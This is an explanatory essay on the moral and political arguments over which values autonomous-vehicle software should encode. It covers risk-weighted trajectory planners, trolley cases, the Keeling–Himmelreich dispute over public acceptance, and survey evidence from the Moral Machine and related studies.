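# Moral arguments and the values programmed into autonomous vehicles

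## What has to be decided, and why it is disputed

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather. Companies already run AVs on public roads. One of them, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Its vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An AV's software controls how fast the vehicle goes, how much room it leaves and when it gives way, and these choices can make the road safer for some people and more dangerous for others. Engineers shape the general pattern of these choices in advance, for every vehicle that runs the software. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers therefore disagree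 about which values the software should follow, and about what kind of argument may settle the matter.

People have already died in crashes that involved automated driving. The philosopher Sven Nyholm recounts several early crashes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023). In 2016 an experimental Google car caused a collision with a bus, and Google promised to change the software to better predict how buses behave. In 2018 Elaine Herzberg became the first pedestrian killed by an automated car when an experimental Uber car struck her as she was crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona.

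### How the software picks a path

An AV's computer must identify what is around the vehicle, predict what other road users will do next, and choose a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company's cars do this. One part of the system combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a picture of nearby objects. Another part predicts how other road users will behave and generates trajectories for the car. A separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory, and the company's 2026 account adds that this check covers physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that competitors increasingly rely instead on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model turns raw sensor data directly into steering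 commands.

Much of this software learns its behaviour from examples and from rewards and penalties in simulation, so nobody writes out a list of moral rules for it, but values are still built into it. Waymo uses an automated "critic" to grade its cars' driving on qualities including safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. These aims can conflict. A car that crawls past every parked van is safer but slower than one that does not, and Waymo gives no weights for such trade-offs in its post.

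Academic work shows the weights more openly. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner that works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and gives every road user a risk value for each of them.
2. It sorts the trajectories by whether they meet certain requirements, among them a maximum acceptable risk.
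3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available class.
4. It carries out the cheapest one for a single time step, and then starts again.

Risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). In ordinary conditions, the planner scores each trajectory by adding penalties for risk, lost mobility and discomfort. If the only way to overtake some cyclists exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, the planner rejects it and the car stays behind them. If no trajectory meets the requirements, the planner scores them by risk alone.

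The question of distribution arises in the risk term. Geisslinger and colleagues build this term from four principles: keep the average risk low, keep the differences between people's risks small, keep the worst possible harm small, and give somewhat less weight to the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. These principles can conflict. Suppose a passenger bears a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.05 on one path, while on another the passenger bears 0.04 and the cyclist 0.03. The first path has the lower total risk (0.06 against 0.07), but the second spreads the risk far more evenly. The planner's choice depends on how much weight the designers gave each principle, which can't be determined by measuring the road.

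Engineers can test in simulation how much a change of principle shifts risk. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran 683 traffic scenarios with three versions of a planner. The "egoistic" version minimised the risk to the AV, the "altruistic" version minimised the risk to other road users, and the "collective" version weighted the two equally. In one scenario, where the AV had to turn left at a T-junction, the egoistic version turned before another vehicle arrived, while the other two stopped to let it pass. Across the scenarios, the collective version took on between 7.5 and 8.7 per cent more risk for the AV than the egoistic version did, and cut the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4 and 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version produced the highest total risk because it shifted so much onto the AV. The exact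 percentages deserve some caution, since the researchers had to set by hand how well other road users could foresee the AV's movements, but it is clear enough that designers change who is exposed to danger when they choose whose risk the car counts.

Jan Hölzer, who works on ethics in technology at the Hamburg University of Technology, points out in *Enter Technico* (2025) that a system designed to minimise the total number of crashes could still shift danger from the people inside vehicles to more vulnerable people outside them. A good safety record therefore does not settle how to balance the interests of these two groups, even if it matches Waymo's claim of a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that this balancing is currently left mainly to the AV's designers.

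### The moral design problem, at a crossing and on a bridge

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2019) asks which values an AV's decision-making algorithm ought to reflect. He calls this the *moral design problem* and notes that it arises in both of the rather different sorts of situation that writers on the subject have in mind.

The first is ordinary driving. An AV is approaching a crossing, and a pedestrian at the kerb might step out. The software has to decide how hard to brake. Keeling models this kind of choice with two possible worlds, one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which she stays put. The software assigns a probability to each world and a value to each outcome. Under the best-known rule, it then picks the action with the highest *expected* value, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible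 outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the pedestrian stepping out is 2 per cent. If she does, holding speed leads to an outcome with a value of −1,000, and slowing down leads to one of −100, because any impact would be lighter. If she stays put, holding speed has a value of 0 and slowing down has a value of −2, for the delay. Holding speed then has an expected value of −20 (0.02 × −1,000) and slowing down has one of about −4 (0.02 × −100, plus 0.98 × −2), so the car slows. If the delay is valued at −20 instead of −2, the expected value of slowing down falls to −21.6, and the car holds its speed. The decision changes even though the prediction about the pedestrian is the same, because a few seconds of other people's time now count for more against a small chance of hitting her.

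The second situation is an emergency. In an example that Keeling adapts from Noah Goodall, an AV is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves into its path. If the AV brakes, it will still hit the bus, and if it steers into the other lane, it will hit the side of the bridge. Braking presumably endangers the people on the bus as well as those in the car, while swerving puts most of the danger on the car's passengers. Waymo (2026) has shown a simulation, which starts from a real event, of its car evading a vehicle going the wrong way. The simulation is evidence that similar emergencies arise, but because the car avoids a collision, it is not evidence that they end in a choice between victims.

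At the crossing, probably no one will be harmed, while on the bridge a crash is unavoidable. In both cases, someone must have decided beforehand how much one person's safety counts against another's safety or convenience. An answer to the moral design problem would have to cover both, and an AV will meet far more cases like the crossing.

### Trolley cases and the trolley problem

Much of the writing about AV crashes borrows from philosophical thought experiments about runaway trolleys (trams), and two terms from those experiments are easy to confuse.

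A *trolley case* is a single imagined choice that meets four conditions in Keeling's definition. The AV must take one of two actions, and the consequences of each are certain. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and the parties' interests conflict, so that neither action satisfies them all. In one example, which Keeling takes from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, an AV can either continue and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

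The bridge example becomes a trolley case once its outcomes are stipulated, for example that braking will kill two people on the bus and swerving will kill the one passenger in the car. A real AV would have only probabilities to work with. The crossing is not a trolley case, because the software does not know whether the pedestrian will step out, it can brake to any degree, and quite often there is a speed that suits everyone.

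The *trolley problem* arises from comparing several cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In the transplant case, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Each act kills one person and saves five, yet the usual verdict is that turning the trolley is permissible and the other two acts are wrong. Nyholm follows the philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm in using "trolley problem" to mean the puzzle of why some people, using some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a greater number, when others, using other methods, may not. A solution would be a principle that explains the difference. One candidate is the distinction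 between killing someone and letting someone die.

Whether the car should hit the five pedestrians or the wall is a question about one case. The trolley problem is the more general question of which features of an act make it right or wrong. The distinction matters for AVs because those features might be present at a crossing as well as in a crash. Nyholm reports Kamm's complaint that many AV scenarios fail to raise the issues that the original trolley cases were meant to bring out.

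### Moral arguments and pro tanto reasons

A *moral argument* is one whose conclusion rests on at least one premise about what is right or wrong, rather than about what people want. A simple one for the crossing starts from the premise that it is wrong to expose a person to a serious risk of death merely to save others a few seconds. Driving past an occupied crossing at full speed does that, so an AV ought to slow down. The second premise is factual, and engineers could check it, but the first is a moral claim that would be true or false whatever a poll found.

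The same conclusion can also be reached from preferences, by arguing that AVs in a city should slow down at crossings because most residents want them to. This argument would support the opposite conclusion if the residents changed their minds. Surveys of moral opinion do not turn it into a moral argument. Hölzer, drawing on work in experimental philosophy, writes that such data may show how people judge but not what they are justified in judging.

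Moral arguments often establish only a *pro tanto reason* rather than a final verdict. Keeling, following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, defines this as a reason with real weight that other reasons can outweigh. For example, the passengers' discomfort is a pro tanto reason against braking hard. If a child runs into the road, the child's safety far outweighs it. The discomfort still counts, though, and on an empty road it is enough to make gentle braking the better choice. On the bridge there may be weighty reasons on both sides. Perhaps the manufacturer owes special protection to the passengers who have trusted its car, and perhaps the number of people on the bus is a reason to protect them instead. Showing that a consideration is a pro tanto reason establishes that the designers must take it into account, but not how much it weighs or whether it outweighs the other reasons.

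### The dispute

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich told Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* that it is a mistake to approach unavoidable crashes as an instance of the trolley problem, for reasons he had set out in a 2018 article. One reason is that people disagree about which moral principles are true, so an answer resting on such principles is unlikely to win broad societal acceptance, meaning roughly that most of a society could live with it. He thinks AVs pose a social choice that calls for a political answer, some kind of compromise between people who hold different values. Keeling agrees that the answer must be broadly acceptable but denies that this makes moral arguments irrelevant. If there is a moral difference between killing and letting die, for example, he thinks there is a pro tanto reason for AV software to reflect it, and that this reason has weight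 whether or not society as a whole shares the principle behind it.

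## The argument that public disagreement rules out a moral answer

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, gives four reasons for caution about using trolley cases to study the ethics of AVs. One is that people disagree too deeply about such cases for a moral solution to serve a whole society. Keeling turns this reason into an argument with a definite structure, which he calls the *Wrong Question Argument*. In numbered steps, it runs:

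1. A successful answer to the moral design problem must win broad societal acceptance.
2. An answer drawn from moral principles rests on principles that many people reject.
3. So an answer drawn from moral principles will not win broad societal acceptance.
4. So the problem calls for a political compromise instead of a moral answer.

Someone who makes this argument can accept that trolley cases show what morality requires in a crash. She denies that the requirements of morality determine which values belong in the software.

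### Himmelreich's text and Keeling's version

Himmelreich's own passage is looser. He defines a solution to a trolley case as a choice between the actions and a justification for that choice, often an abstract moral theory. He thinks that anyone who looks for such a solution is working on the wrong level. Moral philosophy is about how individuals should act, whereas political philosophy is about how people who disagree about values should live together, and he considers AVs mainly a political matter. He calls the right choice in a dilemma "essentially contested", a phrase philosophers use for disputes that persist even among people who know the facts and argue well. He therefore thinks it unlikely that any solution would be broadly accepted. Citing the political philosopher John Rawls, he proposes to start from the diversity of views in a society, and he suggests that "a kind of compromise"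 seems to be needed.

Keeling's most important addition is the requirement in step 1. Himmelreich predicts that moral solutions will not be accepted, but he never states that they have to be. Keeling has good reason to add this, since a prediction that people will reject an answer does not show that anything is wrong with it. But he also weakens the argument by having Himmelreich start from the lack of *unanimous* agreement about moral principles, because agreement would fall short of unanimous even if nine people in ten agreed.

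Keeling also guesses that the underlying worry is legal moralism, the use of law to enforce moral views. On this reading, the public would not accept a law that required manufacturers to build in certain values on the basis of moral arguments. Keeling replies with a comparison to the criminal law, but Himmelreich (2018) does not raise this worry. Himmelreich comes closer to it in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), where he asks how far we should force people to do even what they believe to be right.

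The 2018 passage also supports a reading that does not need step 1. Himmelreich concludes there that, *insofar as* we value the moral diversity of our community, we should recognise that AVs pose primarily a political problem. This suggests a different argument. A rule for AVs binds people with different values, and a society that values this diversity should take it into account when choosing the rule. A trolley case is set up for one person to judge, without considering anyone else's verdict, so verdicts on trolley cases cannot settle the rule by themselves. This argument is harder to refute than Keeling's version, but its conclusion is weaker, because the society may still consider moral arguments among other things.

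Himmelreich also has an objection to trolley cases that does not depend on disagreement. Even if almost everybody agreed on a solution to them, he argues, it would be of limited help because it might not carry over to new situations or to decisions under uncertainty.

### Four senses of acceptance

The argument's strength depends on what "broad societal acceptance" means, but neither philosopher defines it. For example, a legislator might believe that killing is worse than letting die and therefore propose a rule that an AV must never ram one road user to stop a crash that would kill several others. Her society could accept this rule in at least four senses.

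| Sense of acceptance | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the principle | Most people believe the moral principle behind the rule | Most people think that killing is worse than letting die |
| Toleration of the rule | Most people will live with the rule, whatever they think of its grounds | A man who wants AVs to minimise deaths still rides in them |
| Acceptability to reasonable people | Reasonable people could accept the rule, whether or not they do so now | A woman who has never considered the rule could find support for it in her own values |
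| Acceptance of the procedure | Most people accept the way in which the society chose the rule | A man who dislikes the rule recognises the legislature's right to make it |

People can agree with a moral principle but refuse to tolerate a rule that applies it, at least in their own car. Himmelreich (2018) cites a finding by Bonnefon and colleagues that most people would be unwilling to use an AV that made the decisions they themselves consider ethically preferable.

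If acceptance means agreement with the principle, step 3 follows almost directly from step 2, provided that "many people" is a large enough share of the public. But step 1 is then hard to defend, because few laws would meet its requirement. People who support the same law often have different moral reasons for doing so. Himmelreich's compromise would also fail the requirement, since people who need a compromise do not share a principle.

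Toleration is a more plausible requirement. If people cannot tolerate a rule for AVs, they can refuse to ride in the vehicles or vote against the government that allowed them. But people tolerate many rules whose justification they reject, so their rejecting a principle is only weak evidence that they will not tolerate a rule derived from it.

It is also plausible to require that people accept the procedure, but step 3 then fails for a similar reason. A legislator can vote for the ramming rule on moral grounds, and those who lose the vote can recognise the result even if they reject her grounds.

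Himmelreich's argument is strongest when acceptance means acceptability to reasonable people. He told Justice Everywhere that it is reasonable to disagree about what is right, and he compared disagreement over how AVs should handle collisions with disagreement over abortion. On this reading, the number of people who reject the principles doesn't matter, and step 2 must instead claim that people can *reasonably* reject them. A rule supported only by such a principle would then fail the test, but a rule with several independent supports might pass. Step 2 concerns only the principle from which someone happened to derive the rule.

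The requirement of reasonable acceptability is also a moral claim, about what we owe to people on whom we impose rules, and reasonable people disagree about it too. Himmelreich (2020) acknowledges that how we should resolve disagreements "is itself a moral question about which people will disagree". He can't consistently hold that disagreement disqualifies every moral claim, because his own proposal relies on moral claims.

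Step 2 needs evidence however it is read, and Himmelreich offers little. He quotes Thomson's remark that many people have worked on the trolley problem for over a quarter of a century and come up wanting, but she is talking about philosophers failing to explain a set of verdicts, not about the public rejecting a principle. According to Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) observe in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the whole philosophical debate took the verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases to be correct, although none of the explanations convinced many philosophers. For a long time, then, philosophers largely agreed about the cases while disagreeing about the principles. Even that agreement was not secure, since Hölzer notes that Thomson later gave up her verdict on the switch case. Only surveys can establish how much ordinary people disagree.

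### Agreement on a rule without agreement on its grounds

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) explains how people who reject each other's principles can still settle on a rule. In what he calls an *incompletely theorised agreement*, they agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, but leave open the fundamental principle that would justify it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species for different reasons: some think we have obligations to nature, others that the species keep ecosystems stable, and others that an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. Drivers can likewise agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense without much of a theory about criminal punishment.

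Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set whatever sentences would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to crime prevention. The commission adopted neither theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. It gave low-level reasons where it departed from those averages.

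The ramming rule could win support in the same way. A person who thinks killing is worse than letting die will favour it. A person who cares only about the number of deaths may also favour it, if she expects the software to misjudge too often whether ramming would save anyone. A passenger may favour it because he does not want his car to be used as a barrier in other people's emergencies. None of them has to accept the others' reasons, so most people can accept a rule even if it is based on a principle that most people reject. Step 3 therefore does not follow from step 2 when the standard is toleration, and often does not when the standard is reasonable acceptability.

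*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) proposes a computational approach to AV decisions that does not try to define what moral theory requires. The approach is meant to be flexible enough to accommodate several moral positions and to help evaluate whether an AV's decisions are socially acceptable.

Agreement on an abstract principle is much less useful for programming an AV than for writing laws. Sunstein points out that people often agree on such a principle but disagree about what it implies, as when everyone condemns murder but not everyone condemns abortion. Legislatures rely on this when they require regulations to be "reasonable" or to provide "a margin of safety" and leave the details to officials. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreements on abstract formulas crucial to making constitutions.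 Nearly everyone could agree that an AV should be reasonably safe, but the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published requires a maximum acceptable risk and a weight for each of its principles. If the public agrees only on "reasonably safe", the engineers who enter the numbers make the disputed choice themselves.

Agreement on a particular rule also has limits, because it does not guarantee a good outcome. Sunstein concedes that the Sentencing Commission may have carried over judgements based on ignorance or prejudice. AV designers would run the same risk if they settled their disagreements by copying average human driving. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield at crossings varied with the pedestrian's race and age, and warns against building such preferences into the design. Even if everyone agreed to the rule "drive as people normally drive", it would take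 a moral argument to show what was wrong with it.

People who support a rule for different reasons may also disagree about new cases. Suppose an AV could save five lives by knocking down one cyclist and breaking his leg. The passenger's objection still applies, but someone who opposed ramming because killing is worse than letting die might now allow it. If the software's predictions became very reliable, the person who counts deaths would stop supporting the rule altogether.

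Sunstein also designed his account for judges, who must decide many cases quickly and lack a democratic mandate for sweeping reform. He sees no taboo on high-level moral theories in democratic politics, and says they have played a part in causes such as the women's movement. His case for avoiding such theories is therefore weaker for a legislature that writes rules for AVs. The legislature may still be wise to keep its *official* reasons narrow. When judges do this, he writes, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their deepest convictions false.

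### From disagreement to compromise

Some rules may not be accepted in any sense, and step 4 then prescribes a compromise, but not every choice allows one. Himmelreich's main example in 2020 is the left turn across oncoming traffic, which is risky for a large fleet even though the danger of each turn is negligible. A fleet that drives around the block is safer but slower. People who disagree about this trade-off can compromise, for instance by letting AVs turn left only when there is a long gap in traffic. The ramming rule has no such midpoint. A law that allowed ramming only to save more than ten people would offend both those who think it wrong to kill and those who want to save as many people as possible.

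A compromise also needs standards for deciding whose views count and whether to discount unfair ones. Himmelreich relies on a moral judgement when he sets aside discriminatory preferences. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair therefore look for a way to take account of both public morality and moral theory.

In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez defend a political answer. They think lawmakers should ask "What shall we do?" and choose the rules that best serve the general ends of their political community, rather than a compromise between individual preferences. Moral convictions enter this reasoning only as facts about what the community's members value. In support, they imagine that some philosophers have found the true moral theory and told lawmakers what it implies for AVs. Other experts would very likely give incompatible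 advice, and lawmakers would still have to deal with the disagreement, which is a political task. This is a good reason to think that even a correct theory would need a political decision to take effect. It does not show that lawmakers should set the experts' moral arguments aside, since they need some ground for following one expert over another, and the quality of the arguments is an obvious one.

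### What legitimacy adds to correctness

A rule is correct if it is the one AVs ought to follow, and legitimate if those who impose it may properly do so, even on people who think it mistaken. Himmelreich's 2020 article gives the clearest reason for distinguishing the two. He argues that even if we had one correct moral theory, we should not rush to implement its answers, because we value people's freedom to act on their own beliefs, including some mistaken ones. Even in a society that unanimously condemned eating meat, he adds, people might deny that a private firm had any right to regulate it.

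Suppose a car manufacturer works out the right balance between the safety of passengers and that of pedestrians, and installs it in every vehicle without telling anyone. A pedestrian could still fairly ask who gave the company the right to set the level of danger in her street. If an elected legislature instead debated the matter openly and picked a slightly worse balance, she could think the legislature mistaken and still have reason to treat its decision as binding. Legitimacy adds an answer to the questions of who may decide, by what process, and why those who disagree should comply.

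Popularity does not answer these questions. Himmelreich asks whether majority support is enough to justify forcing everyone to comply, and he replies that majority opinion should not settle that either. So popularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to be legitimate. This is awkward for the Wrong Question Argument if acceptance means toleration, because the political objection gets its moral force from legitimacy, and people can tolerate a rule that is not legitimate.

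Himmelreich suggests that companies should open decisions about people's liberty and safety to government regulation, participation by those affected or public deliberation. He also suggests that passengers might set some of their car's driving parameters themselves. This fits his concern for autonomy when a passenger's mistake would affect only her, as with choosing a harsher ride, but not when it would harm others, as with choosing to pass closer to cyclists.

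None of these procedures replaces moral argument. A citizen who takes part in a public deliberation about left turns has to give reasons for her view, and "the risk to pedestrians is too great to justify the time saved" is a moral argument. A legitimate procedure governs how such arguments lead to a binding rule, but it doesn't determine which of them are sound.

### Whether Keeling should have conceded that acceptance is necessary

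Keeling grants step 1, though with varying confidence. He first writes that Himmelreich "is correct" to treat broad societal acceptance as a necessary condition, then that this "might be true", and finally that acceptance "does matter". He believes he can concede this because a necessary condition is only one test among several. For example, a health service can only use a drug it can afford, but the drug must also work. Similarly, an answer to the moral design problem might need public acceptance and also have to pass moral tests.

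The concession is harmless if acceptance means tolerating a rule. If nobody will tolerate a rule, nobody will ride in the cars that follow it, and any safety they would have brought is lost. But if acceptance means agreeing with the principle, he has conceded nearly everything. A public that rejected the distinction between killing and letting die could then veto any answer based on it, and the pro tanto reason he draws from the distinction would never affect the outcome, despite its weight.

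Even toleration causes problems if it is a strict condition. Himmelreich (2018) describes how American tort law could push manufacturers towards discrimination. Damages depend on the victim's income, so a company has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in affluent areas. Suppose that a city's residents came to tolerate this but would not tolerate the slower traffic that equal care would bring. Keeling says that there is a moral reason to reject a collective judgement in favour of immoral principles, so he has reason to reject the discriminatory rule. His concession excludes the fair rule, because the residents would not tolerate it. No successful answer would be left, even though the cars would still have to act in some way.

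If public acceptance is itself a reason for a rule, but one that other reasons can outweigh, the city can compare its options by asking how strong the opposition to equal care is, whether it would fade, and whether avoiding it is worth the injustice. Keeling could have granted that public hostility counts heavily against a rule, and that a binding rule needs a legitimate procedure, without holding that the public's present opinions are enough to rule one out.

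## What surveys show about the principles people accept

The second step of the Wrong Question Argument is that many people reject the principles behind a moral answer. On its simplest reading, this is a claim about public opinion. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence on it by asking people whether they agree with various principles, and sometimes whether they would tolerate a rule that applies one. The results cannot settle whether reasonable people *could* accept a rule, or whether the public would respect the procedure behind it.

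### Approving of a car but not wanting to ride in it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of people living in the United States, with between 182 and 451 participants each. Participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how an AV ought to be programmed on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

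Participants were much less keen to buy such a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy two kinds of AV. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice both to save more people. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they might buy.

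People were still reluctant to buy an AV if the government required it to minimise casualties. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying one was 21 under this requirement and 59 if the government did not regulate the algorithm. Bonnefon and his co-authors warn that such a requirement could cause more deaths than it prevented, because it might delay the adoption of safer cars.

Himmelreich cites this work, but it fits poorly with the argument that Keeling draws from him. Most of these participants accepted the principle that an AV should save the greater number, but disliked being subject to it. So step 2 looks false for this principle, although self-interest might still make the prediction in step 3 come true. A compromise between people with different values would not obviously help, since the conflict is within each person.

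The purchase figures are also more than ten years old, and Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that the figures reflected opinion when the issue was very new to the public. A passenger who hails a driverless taxi does not choose its software as a buyer might, though she can still refuse to get in.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, a larger group that included the same three researchers launched the Moral Machine, a game-like website that presented AV dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions made on the site by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed an AV whose brakes had failed. It would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the user clicked on the outcome she preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine features, such as the number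 of people in each group, their ages, and whether they were crossing legally.

Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, they took the probability that users spared a younger group and subtracted the probability that users spared an older one, averaging over the other features. Since users chose between a younger group and an older one in these dilemmas, the resulting difference of 0.49 means they spared the younger group about 75 times in 100. For staying on course rather than swerving, the difference was only 0.06, according to the article's supplement, which means users kept the car on course about 53 times in 100.

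The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next strongest, in descending order, were for sparing people crossing legally, people of higher social status, fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The preference for staying on course was the weakest. The researchers thought the last two were too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates.

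Almost half a million users also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion affected how strong some preferences were, but none of these reversed any preference. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, reused the human data as a baseline for testing language models. They found no reversal between eastern and western countries either, and little difference between conservatives and progressives. This is some evidence against the idea that opinion about AVs divides into hostile moral camps. Users were not unanimous, though, since about a quarter of choices went against even the strong preference for the young.

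Countries differed more than demographic groups did. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- A *Western* cluster contained North America and much of Europe.
- An *Eastern* cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker there.
- A *Southern* cluster consisted of Latin America together with France and some territories with French influence. Users there had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

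Some of these differences correlated with countries' economies, institutions and cultures. Users from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally, while users from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Users from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the greater number. A manufacturer that sells the same software everywhere could not match all these preferences, though they often differ in how much a feature should count rather than in whether it should count for or against someone.

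### When people may refuse to choose

*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that the design of the Moral Machine made people look far more willing to discriminate than they are. Users who thought the car should ignore sex had no way to say so. If a dilemma set two men against two women, they had to choose which pair the car should spare.

Researchers surveyed 2,352 people from the United States and Britain, recruited to roughly match each country's population. About half had to choose between two groups, for example by saying whether AVs should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7 per cent would save the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it. In another study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred an AV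 that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered personal features such as age and status.

In a published reply defending their method, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's question contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound more attractive. The same policy could have been worded as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it on the questions about sex, fitness and status. But as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues noted, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, so the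 wording did affect people's answers.

The reply also presented unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making 13 decisions, users could state their preferences on nine sliders, one for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The website preset each slider to an estimate of the user's preference, which may have influenced the answers. However, 585,531 users, more than 99 per cent of those who saw the page, moved at least one slider. The table compares the results with Bigman and Gray's. Its percentages come from their second study, and the other entries in the last column come from their first.

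| Preference | Rank in the Moral Machine | Most common slider answer | Answer when equal treatment was an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 1 | Favour humans | Not asked |
| More lives over fewer | 2 | Favour more lives | Most often, save more |
| Young over old | 3 | Favour the young | 61.1% would ignore age |
| Lawful over unlawful | 4 | Favour the lawful | 53.1% would spare the law-abiding |
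| Higher status over lower | 5 | Equal | 84.7% would ignore status |
| Fit over unfit | 6 | Equal | 88.8% would ignore fitness |
| Women over men | 7 | Equal | 92.6% would ignore sex |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 8 | Equal | Most often, treat equally |
| Staying on course over swerving | 9 | Equal | Most often, treat equally |

Bigman and Gray's objection therefore holds for status, fitness and sex. People who favour one group when forced to choose do not generally want AVs to do so as a policy. Awad and his co-authors accept this for status, where they suspect that the forced choices revealed a bias that users would not want anyone to act on. The objection does not apply to the preference for saving more lives, which people express however the question is asked. Age falls between these cases, as people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

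Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found a further problem with the third option. Suppose an AV is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. "Treat them equally" rules out considering their sex, but it does not determine where the car should go. The researchers therefore asked each of 102 participants to consider three ways of being impartial in dilemmas about sex, status and age: staying on course, choosing at random, and alternating between the two kinds of victim.

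Participants preferred the impartial option 90 per cent of the time for sex and 74 per cent for status, but only 41 per cent for age. In the other age dilemmas they chose to save the child. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 102 people took part, but the gap between sex and age is large. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3 per cent of participants wanted young and old treated equally, but much of that apparent consensus seems to have depended on not specifying what the car would actually do.

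### Staying on course or swerving

Keeling's main example is the distinction between killing and letting die. The closest these researchers come to it is the contrast between swerving and staying on course. Awad and colleagues explicitly treat swerving as an action and staying on course as an omission, and use the contrast to test for *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing. This is an imperfect test of Keeling's distinction, because a car that stays on course still runs someone over, and a person might well describe that as killing too.

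The public may care about the distinction between action and inaction even though the Moral Machine's figure for the preference for inaction is only 0.06. The dilemmas behind that figure nearly always gave users some other reason to choose, such as a child on one side and an old man on the other. According to the supplement, the researchers later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. They expected that including these dilemmas with equal weight would have produced a stronger preference for inaction. The figure is also an average over dilemmas with different numbers of victims. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, complain that it therefore cannot show whether people's willingness to swerve depends on how many lives are at stake.

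Some survey results suggest that people care about more than the number of deaths. In the fourth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants gave many points for morality to an algorithm that swerved into a pedestrian to save ten others, but few to an algorithm that did so to save just one. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths would have had no reason to mark the second algorithm down for swerving, since one person dies either way.

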